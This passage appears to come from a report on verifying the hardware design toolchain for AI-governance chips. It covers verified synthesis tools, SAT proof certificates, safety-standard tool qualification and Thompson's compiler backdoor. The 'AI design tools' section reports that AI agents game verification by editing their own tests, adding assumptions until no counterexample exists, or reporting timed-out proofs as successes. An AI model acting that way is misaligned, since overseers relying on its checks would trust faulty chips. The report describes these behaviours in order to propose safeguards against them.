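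Lutsig treats the undefined value `x` as a free choice between 0 and 1, so a proof about the Verilog has to cover both. A designer who wrote `enable = 1'bx` for an unused operating mode would have to prove that the mode never occurs or that the rule holds even with `enable` high. The designer would therefore find the problem before synthesis.

Writing the proof also exposed a trap in Verilog that a tool's author could easily miss:

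```verilog
if (a) b <= 0;
b = 1;
```

The symbol `=` changes `b` immediately, while `<=` changes it at the end of the cycle. If `a` and `b` both start at 0, the first line does nothing and `b` should become 1. But a compiler might turn the first line into a selector that gives 0 when `a` is high and the old value of `b` otherwise. Because `<=` takes effect last, this selector might then override the second line, and `b` would stay at 0. Lööw avoided the problem by making Lutsig reject any module that uses both symbols on the same variable. He found that the current version of Yosys silently mistranslated some of these programs.

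*Reconciling Verified-Circuit Development and Verilog Development* (Lööw, 2022) extends Lutsig to blocks marked `always_comb`, which designers use to ask for logic without memory. Suppose such a block computes `y` from `tmp` and only afterwards computes `tmp` from the inputs. A simulator uses the old value of `tmp`, which requires memory, so the code conflicts with the `always_comb` marking. Commercial tools sometimes stop at such conflicts, sometimes give a warning and sometimes silently build the wrong circuit. Lööw proved that Lutsig always stops when a block's code conflicts with its marking in this way.

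A designer would have to rewrite some of the run gate for Lutsig. The 2021 version supports addition but not subtraction, so `budget - 1` would have to become `budget` plus 2⁶⁴ − 1, which gives the same 64-bit result. It also lacks `assign` statements and accepts only one module at a time. A governance chip's makers could accept these limits in the run gate, but probably not in a whole guarantee processor.

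### Where the proofs stop

Lutsig's netlist consists of registers, lookup tables and carry blocks for one family of Xilinx FPGAs. An unproved program prints it as Verilog, and Vivado then places and routes it. Cosgrove and colleagues later found their two Vivado bugs, one involving a carry block, at this stage. A foundry needs gates from its own library and could not use this netlist, so someone would have to write and justify a new final step for a manufactured governance chip.

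Vericert covers an earlier part of the toolchain, from C to Verilog. Herklotz, Pollard and colleagues (*Formal Verification of High-Level Synthesis*, 2021) built it by adding a hardware back end to CompCert, a formally verified C compiler. They proved in Coq that the Verilog Vericert produces preserves the behaviour of the C program. According to Wickerson, the work took about 1.5 person-years and produced 3,000 lines of code and 8,000 lines of proof.

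The team then tested Vericert with 155,267 random C programs and found a bug in the pretty-printer, the unproved code that writes the finished circuit to a file as Verilog text. After they fixed it, no program gave a run-time error. The tests support the proof, since they found nothing wrong in the part it covers, but the bug would have been just as harmful to a customer as one in the proved code.

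Fe-Si, Lutsig and Vericert all end with an unproved printer, which turns the data structures their theorems cover inside a theorem prover into text files that other companies' tools can read. An error as small as a misplaced width or sign in the printed Verilog can change the circuit. An easy precaution would be to have a second program, written by someone else, read the file back in and compare it with the original data structure.

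Running two verified compilers in sequence may not give a single proof that covers both. Lööw compiled a small program from C to Verilog with Vericert, then from Verilog to a netlist with Lutsig. Both tools base their definitions of Verilog on the same earlier work, but Vericert's proof is in Coq and Lutsig's is in HOL4, so neither prover can combine the two theorems. Lööw also had to edit the C program and the Verilog by hand, partly because Lutsig did not support "less than".

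Researchers can also prove a single step of an ordinary compiler. Many open-source RISC-V processors are written in Chisel, a language that its compiler translates into Verilog through an intermediate language called FIRRTL. Designers can leave out the widths of many signals in FIRRTL, and the compiler works them out. In *A Formally Verified Procedure for Width Inference in FIRRTL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), each connection in the design becomes an inequality. In one example, a register x stores the sum of a 4-bit input and x without its top bit. A sum in FIRRTL is one bit wider than the wider of its two parts, so the width w of x has to satisfy:

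w ≥ max(w − 1, 4) + 1

The smallest solution is 5. The official compiler, firtool, fails on this example because the width of x depends on itself. Other designs have no solution. For example, if a register of unspecified width stores itself plus one, the sum is always one bit too wide for the register.

Wang and colleagues proved that if the inequalities have any solution, they have a unique smallest one, in which every signal is at least as narrow as in any other solution. Taking the smaller width for each signal from two solutions gives another solution, because the required widths never increase when other signals become narrower. The team then wrote a procedure that finds the smallest solution, proved it correct in Rocq (the new name for Coq), and extracted a program that could replace this step of firtool.

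The proof rules out widths too small for the connections in the program, which could cut off the top bits of a budget. It doesn't cover the rest of the compiler, so a later step could still extend a number with the wrong sign. It also leaves out general left shifts by a variable distance, where the width of the result grows exponentially with the width of the distance. Wang and colleagues hope to prove the whole FIRRTL compiler correct eventually.

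### Size and speed

Proven tools usually produce worse hardware, since every optimisation needs its own proof. Lööw compared Lutsig with Vivado on a filter that averages the last four values of a signal, and on the Verilog that Vericert generated from a short C loop:

| Design | Tool | Lookup tables | Carry blocks | Registers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | Vivado | 29 | 2 | 32 |
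| Averaging filter | Lutsig | 32 | 6 | 32 |
| C loop, 32-bit numbers | Vivado | 59 | 27 | 138 |
| C loop, 32-bit numbers | Lutsig | 1,087 | 92 | 225 |
| C loop, 8-bit numbers | Vivado | 49 | 2 | 36 |
| C loop, 8-bit numbers | Lutsig | 326 | 30 | 57 |

The loop does badly because its Verilog contains long `case` statements, which Lutsig turns into a series of full comparisons. The run gate, with one addition, one comparison and a short chain of `if`s, looks much more like the filter, so its penalty would probably be small. A signature checker generated from C could well become many times larger.

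The first version of Vericert produced hardware about as large as that of an existing unproved tool but around ten times slower. Much of the delay came from division, and without division the hardware was about two times slower. Herklotz and Wickerson (2024), in *Hyperblock Scheduling for Verified High-Level Synthesis*, made the hardware faster by running more operations in parallel. An unproved scheduler arranges the operations, and a proven checker compares each schedule with the original program. Vericert's hardware was then about 1.6 times slower than that of Bambu, an unproved tool, with Bambu's optimisations off, and 3.6 times slower with them on.

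These figures matter less for a governance chip than for an ordinary product. A run gate might receive a new licence every ninety days, so it would hardly matter if checking the signature took ten milliseconds instead of one. Speed matters more for the guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose, because it also has to recheck some of the accelerator's work. If it were several times slower, it could recheck correspondingly less.

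### Certificates from SAT solvers

A certificate is useful because finding a proof can be very hard while checking it is easy. If a SAT solver finds an input on which two circuits differ, anyone can confirm the result by trying that input. If the solver reports that no such input exists, there is no example to try, which is why many solvers can write a proof log that others can check.

In the two-bit run gate, the RTL computed `enable` as b₁ OR b₀, and the netlist computed it as NOT (NOT b₁ AND NOT b₀). If the two ever differed, one would be 1 and the other 0. The circuit that gives 1 needs at least one budget bit to be 1, and the circuit that gives 0 needs both to be 0. The solver therefore has to show that these three statements contradict each other:

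1. b₁ or b₀ is 1.
2. b₁ is 0.
3. b₀ is 0.

The log needs only two lines. Statements 1 and 2 imply that b₀ is 1, which contradicts statement 3. Both lines use resolution, a rule that combines two statements and cancels a variable they disagree about. A log for a real circuit can have millions of lines and use somewhat more complicated rules, but the checker still only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones and that the last is a contradiction. Researchers have written such checkers in ACL2, Coq and HOL4 and proved them correct, so nobody has to trust the solver.

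Lutsig uses this method for its last step inside HOL4. An unproved program decides how to pack the logic into lookup tables, and a SAT solver shows that each table matches the logic it replaces. HOL4 then reconstructs the solver's proof using its own rules. A mistake by the packing program or the solver would make the run fail but could not lead to a false theorem. Lööw chose this approach so that a better packing program could replace his simple one later without a new proof. The approach makes compilation slower, and the SAT step took about 50 of the roughly 60 seconds Lutsig needed for the 32-bit loop.

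A proof log guarantees that the formula has no solution, but not that the formula describes the two circuits. Even a perfect log would not have revealed the bugs that Pardalos and colleagues described in commercial equivalence checkers, because the solver would have correctly solved a formula that misdescribed the circuits. Certificates therefore need to come with a simple or proven translation from circuits to formulas.

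### Proof-carrying hardware

A model checker can also produce a certificate for a property that must hold in every cycle. The certificate is a stronger statement that implies the property, as the run gate's u + b = g (cycles used plus budget equals cycles granted) implies u ≤ g. Anyone who receives this equation can check it with three questions:

| Question | Answer for the run gate |
|---|---|
| Does the statement hold after reset? | Yes, since u, b and g are all zero |
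| If it holds in one cycle, does it hold in the next? | Yes, in each of the five cases in the earlier table |
| Does it imply the property? | Yes, since b cannot be negative |

A SAT solver can answer all three without having to find the equation, which is the hard part.

*Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* (Isenberg and Wehrheim, 2014) uses such certificates for trade between a supplier and a customer who doesn't fully trust the supplier. The supplier designs a circuit for the customer's FPGA, runs a model-checking algorithm called IC3 to find the stronger statement, and sends the circuit and the statement to the customer. The customer combines the circuit with its own copy of the property and asks the three questions. The name "proof-carrying hardware" comes from an older idea for software, in which a program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run.

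If an attacker changes the circuit or the certificate in transit, the check fails unless the certificate is still a valid proof that the circuit has the property. This holds even if the attacker is the supplier. A state could therefore accept a governance chip's netlist and certificate from a rival's engineers, as long as it wrote the property and ran the check itself. But the rival could still add anything the property doesn't forbid, such as a circuit that leaks keys.

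Checking a certificate can take far less time than finding the proof. For a 128-bit multiplier that works over several cycles, IC3 needed 73,910 seconds (more than 20 hours) to show that the circuit matched its specification, while checking the certificate took 0.17 seconds. The speedup varied widely across five problems from a 2013 model-checking competition. Checking was about 675 times faster than finding the proof for one problem, but less than three times faster for another, which IC3 had solved in only three seconds. The certificates were under 1.5 kilobytes, whereas an earlier method that sent the full log of a SAT solver needed up to 700 megabytes.

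Isenberg and Wehrheim still have to trust their checker and the program that combines the circuit with the property. The checker shares its file reader and SAT solver with the IC3 program that produces the certificates, so a bug in either could affect both programs. They suggest adding a solver log for the second question, but their reason is speed. Rival states could go further and each write a checker from scratch, which is a modest job because the checker handles only three questions.

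Software on a governance chip could come with certificates too. If firmware checks the licences, engineers might verify it with VeriFast, a tool for proving C programs correct that has not itself been proved correct. In *Certifying C program correctness with respect to CompCert with VeriFast*, Wils and Jacobs (2021) describe an experimental extension that writes a Coq script after each successful run. The script proves the program correct first under a definition of C that mirrors VeriFast's, and then under CompCert's definition. Engineers can combine the second proof with CompCert's own theorem to extend the result to the machine code.

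### Vera

Vera, an equivalence checker built and proved correct in Coq, combines a proven tool with certificates. The proven part translates the question of whether two circuits match into a formula, a step that a solver's log leaves unchecked. An outside solver then works on the formula, and a Coq extension called SMTCoq checks the solver's reasoning. If Vera accepts two circuits, people have to trust Coq and the definitions of the circuits, but not the solver.

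In preliminary results that Wickerson presented in July 2025, Vera verified 44 of the 60 circuits it was tested on from the EPFL benchmarks, a standard academic collection, within a few minutes. That is encouraging for the run gate, which is simpler than many of the circuits on which equivalence checkers compete. It is less encouraging for the wide multipliers in a signature checker. Ordinary equivalence checkers already struggle with those, and Vera can only check a proof if its solver finds one. Wickerson also lists undefined behaviour as a subtlety. Vera's developers have to decide what it means for two designs to match when one contains an `x`, and a reviewer would need to read that definition carefully.

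### Proofs written by AI

The main obstacle to proving more tools and chips correct has been the labour. AI systems can now do some of it, and a theorem prover's core, or kernel, checks their proofs as it would anyone else's, so it rejects invalid steps however confidently the AI presents them. Someone still has to check that the AI hasn't added a convenient axiom or proved a theorem about the wrong circuit.

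In *CktFormalizer*, Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol write circuits in a hardware language inside the theorem prover Lean. On 30 problems, they asked the agent to prove that a circuit was equivalent to another description of it. Lean's kernel accepted complete proofs for 16 of the problems (53.3%), and for 19 (63.3%) when the agent could see what remained to be proved after each step.

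These proofs apply to the Lean version of a circuit. The program that turns it into Verilog has no correctness proof, so Xiong and colleagues tested the Verilog separately with simulation and Yosys. In one run, a divider and a memory passed Lean's type checks and produced Verilog, but the divider never finished its simulation and the memory gave the wrong signal when full. The type checks had shown only that the designs were well formed, and nobody had yet proved that they behaved correctly.

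*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026), an August preprint, describes the most ambitious attempt so far, a small RISC-V chip. Over five weeks, Jason Hickey directed a small group of Claude agents that wrote the chip's design, a compiler and a simple operating program, along with proofs in Lean. No human wrote any of the RTL or reviewed any of the proofs. On 10 August he submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, which puts many people's small designs on one manufacturing run, and he revised it before the deadline.

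In the first submission, 288 of the chip's 902 flip-flops, or 31.9%, came from sources that Lean's kernel had checked. The AI agents wrote the RTL for the other 614 without such a check. The revised chip has 1,468 flip-flops, and Hickey counts 288 in the same group of blocks, which would be about a fifth. He gives no percentage himself because he had not repeated his comparison with the final layout.

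The 288 flip-flops belong to circuits that multiply and add numbers and to the circuits that feed data through them. The RISC-V core and the control logic were not checked. A governance chip's control logic would include the run gate, so this chip is not yet a model for a governance chip, even though the run gate would be easier to prove than much of what the agents proved.

The checks also change between the specification and the netlist. Lean covers the step from the specification to the files that the agents' program generates. SAT checks in Yosys then compare those files with the Verilog that the design software reads, and that Verilog with the netlist. Hickey writes that these links could not be proved in Lean because no public program could translate general Verilog into it. However, LibreLane, the software that laid out the chip, normally uses Yosys for synthesis too, so if Yosys misreads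 the Verilog, the same error could affect both the synthesis and the check.

Hickey spent his time on the theorem statements. For each one, the agents also wrote a simpler version and proved that the original implied it, so that a reader who relied on it would not believe more than Lean had checked. A regulator could use the same method for the run gate, reading E ≤ G and leaving the kernel to check u + b = g, but this would not help with a property that nobody had thought to state.

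Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record, as expected with a kernel that rejects them. The agents' other work was less reliable. While they worked on pure mathematics for two weeks, their list of errors caught reached number 256 and included outdated citations and measurements quoted too broadly. Hickey also withdrew an estimate of what verification had cost, after a second run changed the ratio by a factor of 52. His claim that AI makes verification economical therefore rests mainly on how much the agents produced. They wrote the 5,067 lines of the proven compiler and the rest of the chip project in seven days. Vericert took 1.5 person-years, but the two compilers do very different jobs.

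All of this is one author's account of his own project, and he is a specialist who had built a theorem prover long before. The preprint contains no measurements from a finished chip, which the supplier estimates it will deliver on 12 May 2027. Anyone can recheck the proofs before then by running the Lean files, which he made public on 16 August, through the kernel again. The links that rest on Yosys would benefit more from a second check, preferably with an equivalence checker that shares no code with it.

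## Tool qualification in aviation, automotive and industrial standards

Companies that make chips for aircraft, cars and industrial plants mostly use commercial tools that have not been proved correct. The safety standards in these industries allow this if the companies can show that something else would catch a tool's mistakes, or if they collect enough evidence about the tool itself, which engineers call tool qualification. A regulator approving the toolchain for a governance chip would probably start from these rules.

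### Aviation: DO-254

DO-254 (April 2000) is the main guidance on electronic hardware in civil aircraft. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) and the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) explain how regulators in Europe and the United States apply it to ASICs and FPGAs. Their rules on tools are almost identical. Neither document is compulsory, but a company that takes another route must get the regulator's approval for it.

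The rules separate design tools, which can put an error into the chip, from verification tools, which can only miss one. For each tool, the company works through a flow chart:

1. It records the tool's version, operating environment, purpose and limitations.
2. It decides whether to have the tool's output independently assessed. If this assessment covers the errors the tool could introduce or miss, the company needs no further evidence about the tool, not even a formal review of its bug reports.
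3. Without such an assessment, the company continues if the tool is a design tool for hardware of levels A to C, or a verification tool for levels A or B. Level A is for hardware whose failure could be catastrophic.
4. It may present the tool's history, with data to show that this history is relevant to the planned use.
5. It qualifies the tool, for which it can follow DO-330, a separate guideline on tools.

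Neither EASA nor the FAA accepts previous use alone as a reason to skip further assessment of a tool, although the original text could be read as allowing this. For a design tool, a history of use can fill particular gaps in the evidence but cannot replace the rest of it.

Many companies can stop at the second step. In an example from the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022), a company that simulates the circuit after layout and tests the physical chip against its requirements needs no further assessment of its synthesis and layout tools. It can check the simulator by repeating some of the tests on the chip or in a dissimilar simulator.

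For the run gate, this would be rather weak evidence. The stated purpose of the independent assessment is to cover a tool's potential errors completely, but simulations and physical tests cover only a sample of the circuit's behaviour. They would catch a subtractor that never works but would probably miss one that fails at a single value of `budget`, since no test can try all 2⁶⁴ values. An equivalence check covers every value, so it would be a stronger independent assessment than the one in the FAA's example.

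Both regulators also expect companies to read the reports from the synthesis and layout tools. If a run gate had two budget registers for protection, an engineer might notice then that the tool had merged them.

In aviation, companies can submit much less paperwork for a simple device than for a complex one. The FAA judges simplicity by the content of the design, so a complex device does not qualify even if a formal tool has verified it exhaustively. The run gate, with one clock and one counter, would probably count as simple, but the guarantee processor would not, however good its proof. The rules on tools apply to both.

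### Cars: ISO 26262

Under part 8, clause 11 of ISO 26262, engineers make two judgements about each tool, which Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* sets out. The tool's impact is TI1 if they can argue that a malfunction could not introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Error detection is TD1 if they have high confidence that something will prevent or detect the malfunction and its wrong output. It is TD2 if their confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases. The two judgements determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

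| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Engineers have to qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, but not at TCL1.

The name "confidence level" causes a lot of confusion. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, while Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel* describes it as low. Bagnara means the confidence that engineers need to have in the tool, which fits the table better, because they need little confidence in a tool if later checks will catch its mistakes. A supplier that advertises a "TCL1 tool" is therefore making a claim about how the tool is used, and Siemens warns that a tool cannot "achieve" a TCL.

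For tools that need it, the standard lists four qualification methods. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1*, an article from Synopsys, describes what each involves:

| Method | Evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Confidence from use | Records of comparable use, including any malfunctions | Unsuitable for a new or greatly changed tool |
| 1b. Evaluation of the development process | An assessment of how the supplier builds the tool | Needs access to the supplier's internal process |
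| 1c. Validation | Tests showing that the tool meets its requirements in the intended use | Covers only the uses that the tests include |
| 1d. Development to a safety standard | Evidence that the supplier followed suitable parts of a standard | No safety standard fully fits EDA tools |

The standard rates each method as recommended or highly recommended, depending on the TCL and on the product's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Synopsys recommends validation for most EDA tools. Siemens also chose validation, which the standard highly recommends for the most demanding ASILs. Siemens argues that auditing a process does not guarantee that people followed it.

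The current edition dates from 2018. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of the next edition of part 8, so voting should end in early January 2027 (ISO, 2026). The draft still covers confidence in software tools.

### Industrial equipment: IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety-related electronics. The current edition, the second, was published in April 2010 (IEC, 2010). It divides development tools into three classes (EL-Sayed, *IEC 61508*, 2024). A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the executable code. A T2 tool tests or verifies the design or code, so its errors can hide a defect but not create one. A T3 tool, such as an optimising compiler, produces output that can become part of the executable code, and a company needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation.

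These classes are for software tools, but by analogy a synthesis tool would be T3 and an equivalence checker T2. The class depends only on what the tool does, so a synthesis tool would stay T3 no matter how thoroughly engineers check its netlists.

EL-Sayed criticises this scheme because the requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not increase with the safety level of the product, and because nobody has to analyse the risk from tool errors. A T1 tool therefore gets no scrutiny even if its errors could affect safety. For example, if a requirements database lost the requirement that each licence works only once, engineers could build and verify a run gate that accepts the same licence indefinitely.

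The third edition of IEC 61508 should bring it closer to ISO 26262. In the draft that EL-Sayed presented, engineers use a tool's impact, the chance of detecting its errors and the safety level to find the required confidence level, from 1 to 4. At the highest safety level, a tool that generates part of the product needs confidence level 4 if nothing detects its errors, but only level 1 if a check of its direct output detects them. A verification tool needs level 3 if nothing detects its errors. For level 4, the draft strongly favours evidence about the tool's internal architecture and the testing of its individual modules, which usually only the supplier could provide.

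The final text may differ from that draft. IEC (2026) lists new requirements for development tools among the changes to part 3, which covers software. The IEC registered the final draft in June. Voting on part 2 closed on 13 November. The safety consultancy exida expects publication in late 2026 or early 2027, along with a new part of more than 100 pages on semiconductors.

### Classifying the run gate's tools

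Suppose the makers of a run gate follow ISO 26262 and treat E ≤ G as a safety requirement. They might classify their tools like this:

| Tool | Impact | Detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis tool, with an equivalence check of every netlist | TI2: it could produce a gate that stays open | TD1: the check should find any such change | TCL1 |
| Synthesis tool, without that check | TI2: same reason | TD3: tests cover only a sample of behaviour | TCL3 |
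| Equivalence checker | TI2: it could accept a faulty netlist | TD3: no later step rechecks its result | TCL3 |

These ratings involve some judgement. Engineers who simulated the final netlist very thoroughly might claim TD2 in the second row, which would give TCL2, but they would still have to qualify the synthesis tool.

The third row does not give the checker TD1, even though a checker's mistake does harm only if the synthesis tool has made one too. The synthesis tool was exempt from qualification because of the checker. If the checker were then exempt because of the synthesis tool, the company would have no evidence about either. To avoid this circular reasoning, the company can qualify the checker, compare its result with that of an unrelated checker, or have it write a certificate for each result.

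The TD1 in the first row also depends on the two tools failing independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that the synthesis tool gets one design in 1,000 wrong and the checker misses one wrong netlist in 1,000. If these failures are unrelated, an error gets past both tools once in a million designs. If instead the tools share a parser that causes a tenth of the synthesis errors, and the checker misses all of those, an error gets through about once in 10,000 designs, a hundred times as often. A small amount of shared code can therefore matter more than the checker's own error rate.

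Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* criticises suppliers who claim TD1 based on a toolchain made entirely by one company. It notes that code which compiles cleanly in all of one supplier's tools can reveal problems in another's. The article promotes the tools of OneSpin, which had a commercial motive for this criticism because it competed with the largest suppliers until Siemens bought it in 2021. However, the same weakness affects Yosys when engineers use it both to synthesize a design and to check the result.

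The first row would also change if the design had a second budget register to detect tampering. An equivalence check would not reveal that the synthesis tool had removed that register, so that malfunction is rated TD3. In *Tool Classification*, Reactive Systems rated each possible malfunction of its own testing tool, Reactis. In most uses at least one malfunction was rated TD3, so the company generally puts the whole tool at TCL3. By the same reasoning, the synthesis tool for a run gate protected by a second register is TCL3 even with an equivalence check after it, unless engineers also count the registers and simulate a flipped bit.

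### What counts as evidence, and who provides it

Before evaluating a tool under ISO 26262, engineers have to specify what they are evaluating. Bagnara lists the tool's identity, its configuration, its intended use, the environment it runs in, the highest ASIL and the qualification methods. For the run gate, the specification might cover one release of Design Compiler on one version of Linux, with register moving switched off, used for Verilog without signed values.

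The engineers then validate the tool mainly by testing it. They run designs whose correct output they know, including some that resemble the product, and investigate any wrong output. The clause on validation, as quoted in a reader's comment below the Semiconductor Engineering article, also requires them to analyse the consequences of each malfunction, find ways to avoid or detect it, and examine how the tool reacts to abnormal conditions such as incomplete input. A tool can therefore pass with known bugs if the company can avoid or detect them. The tests also have to combine features, as the Equifuzz bugs showed.

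A tool's history is harder to use as evidence. The FAA lists things that could support its use, including many users, similar operating conditions, a good reputation and a list of known errors, none of which affects the planned use. It advises a company that has not used the tool on an earlier device to choose independent assessment instead.

EL-Sayed shows that to claim with 95% confidence that a piece of embedded software will run for a million hours between failures, it must first run for three million hours without a failure. By the same formula, a company would need about three million correct and representative designs to show that a synthesis tool gets fewer than one design in a million wrong. That is far more designs than anyone manufactures. Users would also have to notice and report every failure.

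The company that makes the product remains responsible for the tools it uses, although suppliers do much of the qualification work. The reader who quoted the clause asked whether EDA companies should do the validation, and another reader agreed that it could be too expensive for a design house. Many suppliers offer qualification kits with test results and a certificate from an outside body such as TÜV SÜD. Siemens advises customers to look for disclaimers that hand the responsibility back to them, and to check that the supplier will keep its evidence for 20 years after release.

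A certificate is only useful if it matches how the customer uses the tool. Some certificates apply to a whole sequence of tools, and Siemens warns that even a slight difference from that sequence voids them. Siemens also rejects certificates that claim to cover all future versions of a tool, since new versions bring new features and uses. The FAA likewise ties a tool's history to a specific version and expects a company using another version to analyse the differences. New failures appeared with some Vivado upgrades, which supports this caution.

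### How well the rules fit a governance chip

A regulator could adopt many of these rules almost unchanged. It could approve exact tool versions and settings, demand the list of known bugs, require an independent check of every netlist, and treat the checker as a TCL3 tool.

The safety levels fit a governance chip less well. An ASIL depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether a driver could control it. A run gate that stays open does not injure anyone directly, so this calculation would give it a low rating or none. The regulator would simply have to decide that the gate should be treated as an ASIL D component.

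A more serious problem is that these rules address accidental faults. Apart from the hazard and risk analysis, the new part 2 of IEC 61508 has no requirements for malevolent action and refers readers to separate security standards (IEC, 2026). A hostile supplier could satisfy all four of the ISO 26262 methods. A dormant trojan leaves the tool's history clean, an auditor sees the development process that the supplier presents, and a tool can pass a validation suite that its makers have seen.

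Independent assessment of the output works better against sabotage, because it can catch a wrong netlist whether the error was accidental or deliberate. Rival states need a stricter standard of independence than aviation, where a different method or a different engineer can be enough. The state that would suffer from the fault should have authority over the checking tool and the people who run it. EASA lets the applicant propose the assessment, which makes sense when the applicant also wants the aircraft to be safe. A state that distrusts the maker of a governance chip should write and run the assessment itself.

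Security standards are designed with attackers in mind, but their requirements for design tools are light. Common Criteria is an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate security products, such as smart-card chips, at seven assurance levels. From level 4, developers have to identify their development tools and document the meaning of the language statements and options they use. From level 5, they also have to keep the tools under configuration control. The documentation requirement would at least force a governance chip's designers to explain how their synthesis tool handles an undefined value. Evaluators also examine the security of the development site and try to break into the product.

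FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, likewise relies mainly on documentation. Developers must record details such as the compilers, versions and settings they use for a module's software. At the second of its four levels and above, they must write the designs of custom chips in a high-level hardware language such as Verilog.

Neither security standard has a table like the one in ISO 26262, in which engineers ask what would happen if the synthesis tool made a mistake and who would notice. Common Criteria is more useful for controlling who can alter the design, and ISO 26262 is more useful for checking the synthesis tool's translation of it. A governance chip would need both standards, and each side would also need to check the netlist.

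### AI design tools

The three leading EDA suppliers, Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys, have begun to offer AI agents that write designs and operate other tools (Wang, 2026, *Between Spark and Silicon*). Cadence announced ChipStack, which works on the early stages of design, and Siemens introduced agents in its Questa One verification software that help to plan, run and debug tests. Synopsys reported that one selected workflow reached validated RTL up to 50 times faster. Wang cautions that the suppliers' figures come from different tasks and baselines, and that none measures the time needed to deliver a whole chip.

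Such agents are difficult to qualify by the usual methods. Validation relies on a tool giving the same output in use as it did in testing, but an agent may write different Verilog each time. Its behaviour can also change when the supplier updates the model, and engineers cannot easily define the limits of its use when requests are made in plain English. Rajesh Velegalati of Keysight EDA argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Limiting AI/ML Tools To Ensure Physical AI Safety, Security* that companies should treat AI tools as development tools and qualify their use, with reproducible, auditable output and a human making the final decision.

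A common reply is that engineers can check an AI's output like any other. Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification First*, a sponsored article by Axiomise, argues that deterministic programs must always validate what an AI produces. Axiomise sells formal verification, but its argument is convincing for generated designs. If an agent writes the run gate, the agent's tool impact is TI2. A formal proof of the Verilog then gives TD1, and therefore TCL1. Once engineers have saved and verified a file, it doesn't matter whether the agent could produce it again. Human designers don't write identical Verilog twice either, and no standard requires them to. The case is even clearer for AI-written proofs, because a theorem prover's kernel checks every step.

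This reply assumes that the agent cannot change the check. Wang describes agents that cheat by editing their own test until the design passes, or by strengthening the assumptions until no counterexample is possible. An agent whose proof of u + b = g fails could add the assumption that no licence arrives while the accelerator is running. The solver would then skip one of the five cases in the run gate's table and report success even if the design handled that case wrongly. Wang therefore proposes that people set the requirements, assumptions and mandatory checks in advance, and that any change require separate approval. He adds that a second AI model is not necessarily an independent judge, because both models may share training data or work from the same mistaken specification.

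AI verification tools are harder to justify than AI design tools, because there may be no later check on them. ChipAgents, a start-up whose engineers are also quoted in the Semiconductor Engineering article, has agents that write tests overnight to reach untested parts of a design. EASA and the FAA already have a rule that fits some such products. A tool that generates tests and uses coverage to decide when verification is complete counts as a verification tool, and the company has to assess it at levels A and B.

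Suppose such an agent stops too early or reports a timed-out proof as a success. If nobody checks the underlying results, this is a TD3 error and the agent is a TCL3 tool, so the company has to qualify it even though its output varies. It would be easier to let the agent suggest tests and find the causes of failures, but take every pass or fail directly from the solver's log. For the run gate, that log covers only 65 comparisons and a short proof, so an engineer could read all the results in an afternoon.

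## Deliberately compromised design tools

Tool qualification assumes that the people who make a tool want it to work. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in 1984 what can happen if they don't. His example was a compiler, which translates human-readable source code into the binary code a computer runs.

### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described two changes he had made to the Unix C compiler. The first made the compiler translate `login`, the program that checks users' passwords, into a binary that also accepted a password Thompson had chosen. The source code of `login` was unchanged, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon have become suspicious.

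The second change hid the first. The C compiler is itself a C program, so each version compiles the next. Thompson made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and deleted both changes from the source. After that, anyone who rebuilt the compiler from its clean source got a compiler that still contained them.

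Thompson also gave a harmless example of a binary retaining something that its source no longer contains. To add the symbol `\v` for a vertical tab to C, a programmer first has to state in the compiler's source that it means character 11. After compiling that source once, the programmer can rewrite it to define `\v` as `\v`, leaving the number 11 only in the binary.

Thompson concluded that nobody can rule out such an attack by reading source code. He added that he could equally have used an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, and that the lower the level, the harder the change is to detect. Karger and Schell had already described a self-preserving trapdoor ten years earlier, in a security review for the US Air Force. Thompson had tried the attack on colleagues. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* recounts that another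 group at Bell Labs used the altered compiler, which had a bug that made it grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The group noticed and experimented until the self-copying broke, but Thompson isn't sure they ever realised what they had found.

### The same argument for chips

A synthesis tool translates Verilog into a netlist, just as a compiler translates source code into a binary. If somebody altered the tool to recognise the run gate, the netlist could follow a different rule even though the published Verilog was correct and the proof that u + b = g was valid.

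This would be simpler than Thompson's attack. He needed the second change because Unix users had the compiler's source and could rebuild it. Customers of Synopsys and Cadence normally receive only binaries, so an attacker inside the company would not need to maintain clean source code for them. An attacker targeting an open-source tool such as Yosys, which is written in C++, could instead alter the C++ compiler that builds it, and the source code of both programs would look clean. Solt and Razavi, among others, have also shown that bugs and settings in design tools can help hide a malicious change from people who review only the source.

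There appears to be no publicly documented case of a compromised commercial design tool altering a shipped chip. The real attacks on development tools that Wheeler lists all involved software. In the XcodeGhost attack of 2015, developers used a counterfeit copy of Apple's Xcode that added malicious code to their iPhone apps. The security company FireEye estimated that more than 4,000 apps were infected. In Operation ShadowHammer, which Kaspersky Lab disclosed in 2019, attackers changed one line in the development software at three or more games companies so that the compiled programs included a tampered library.

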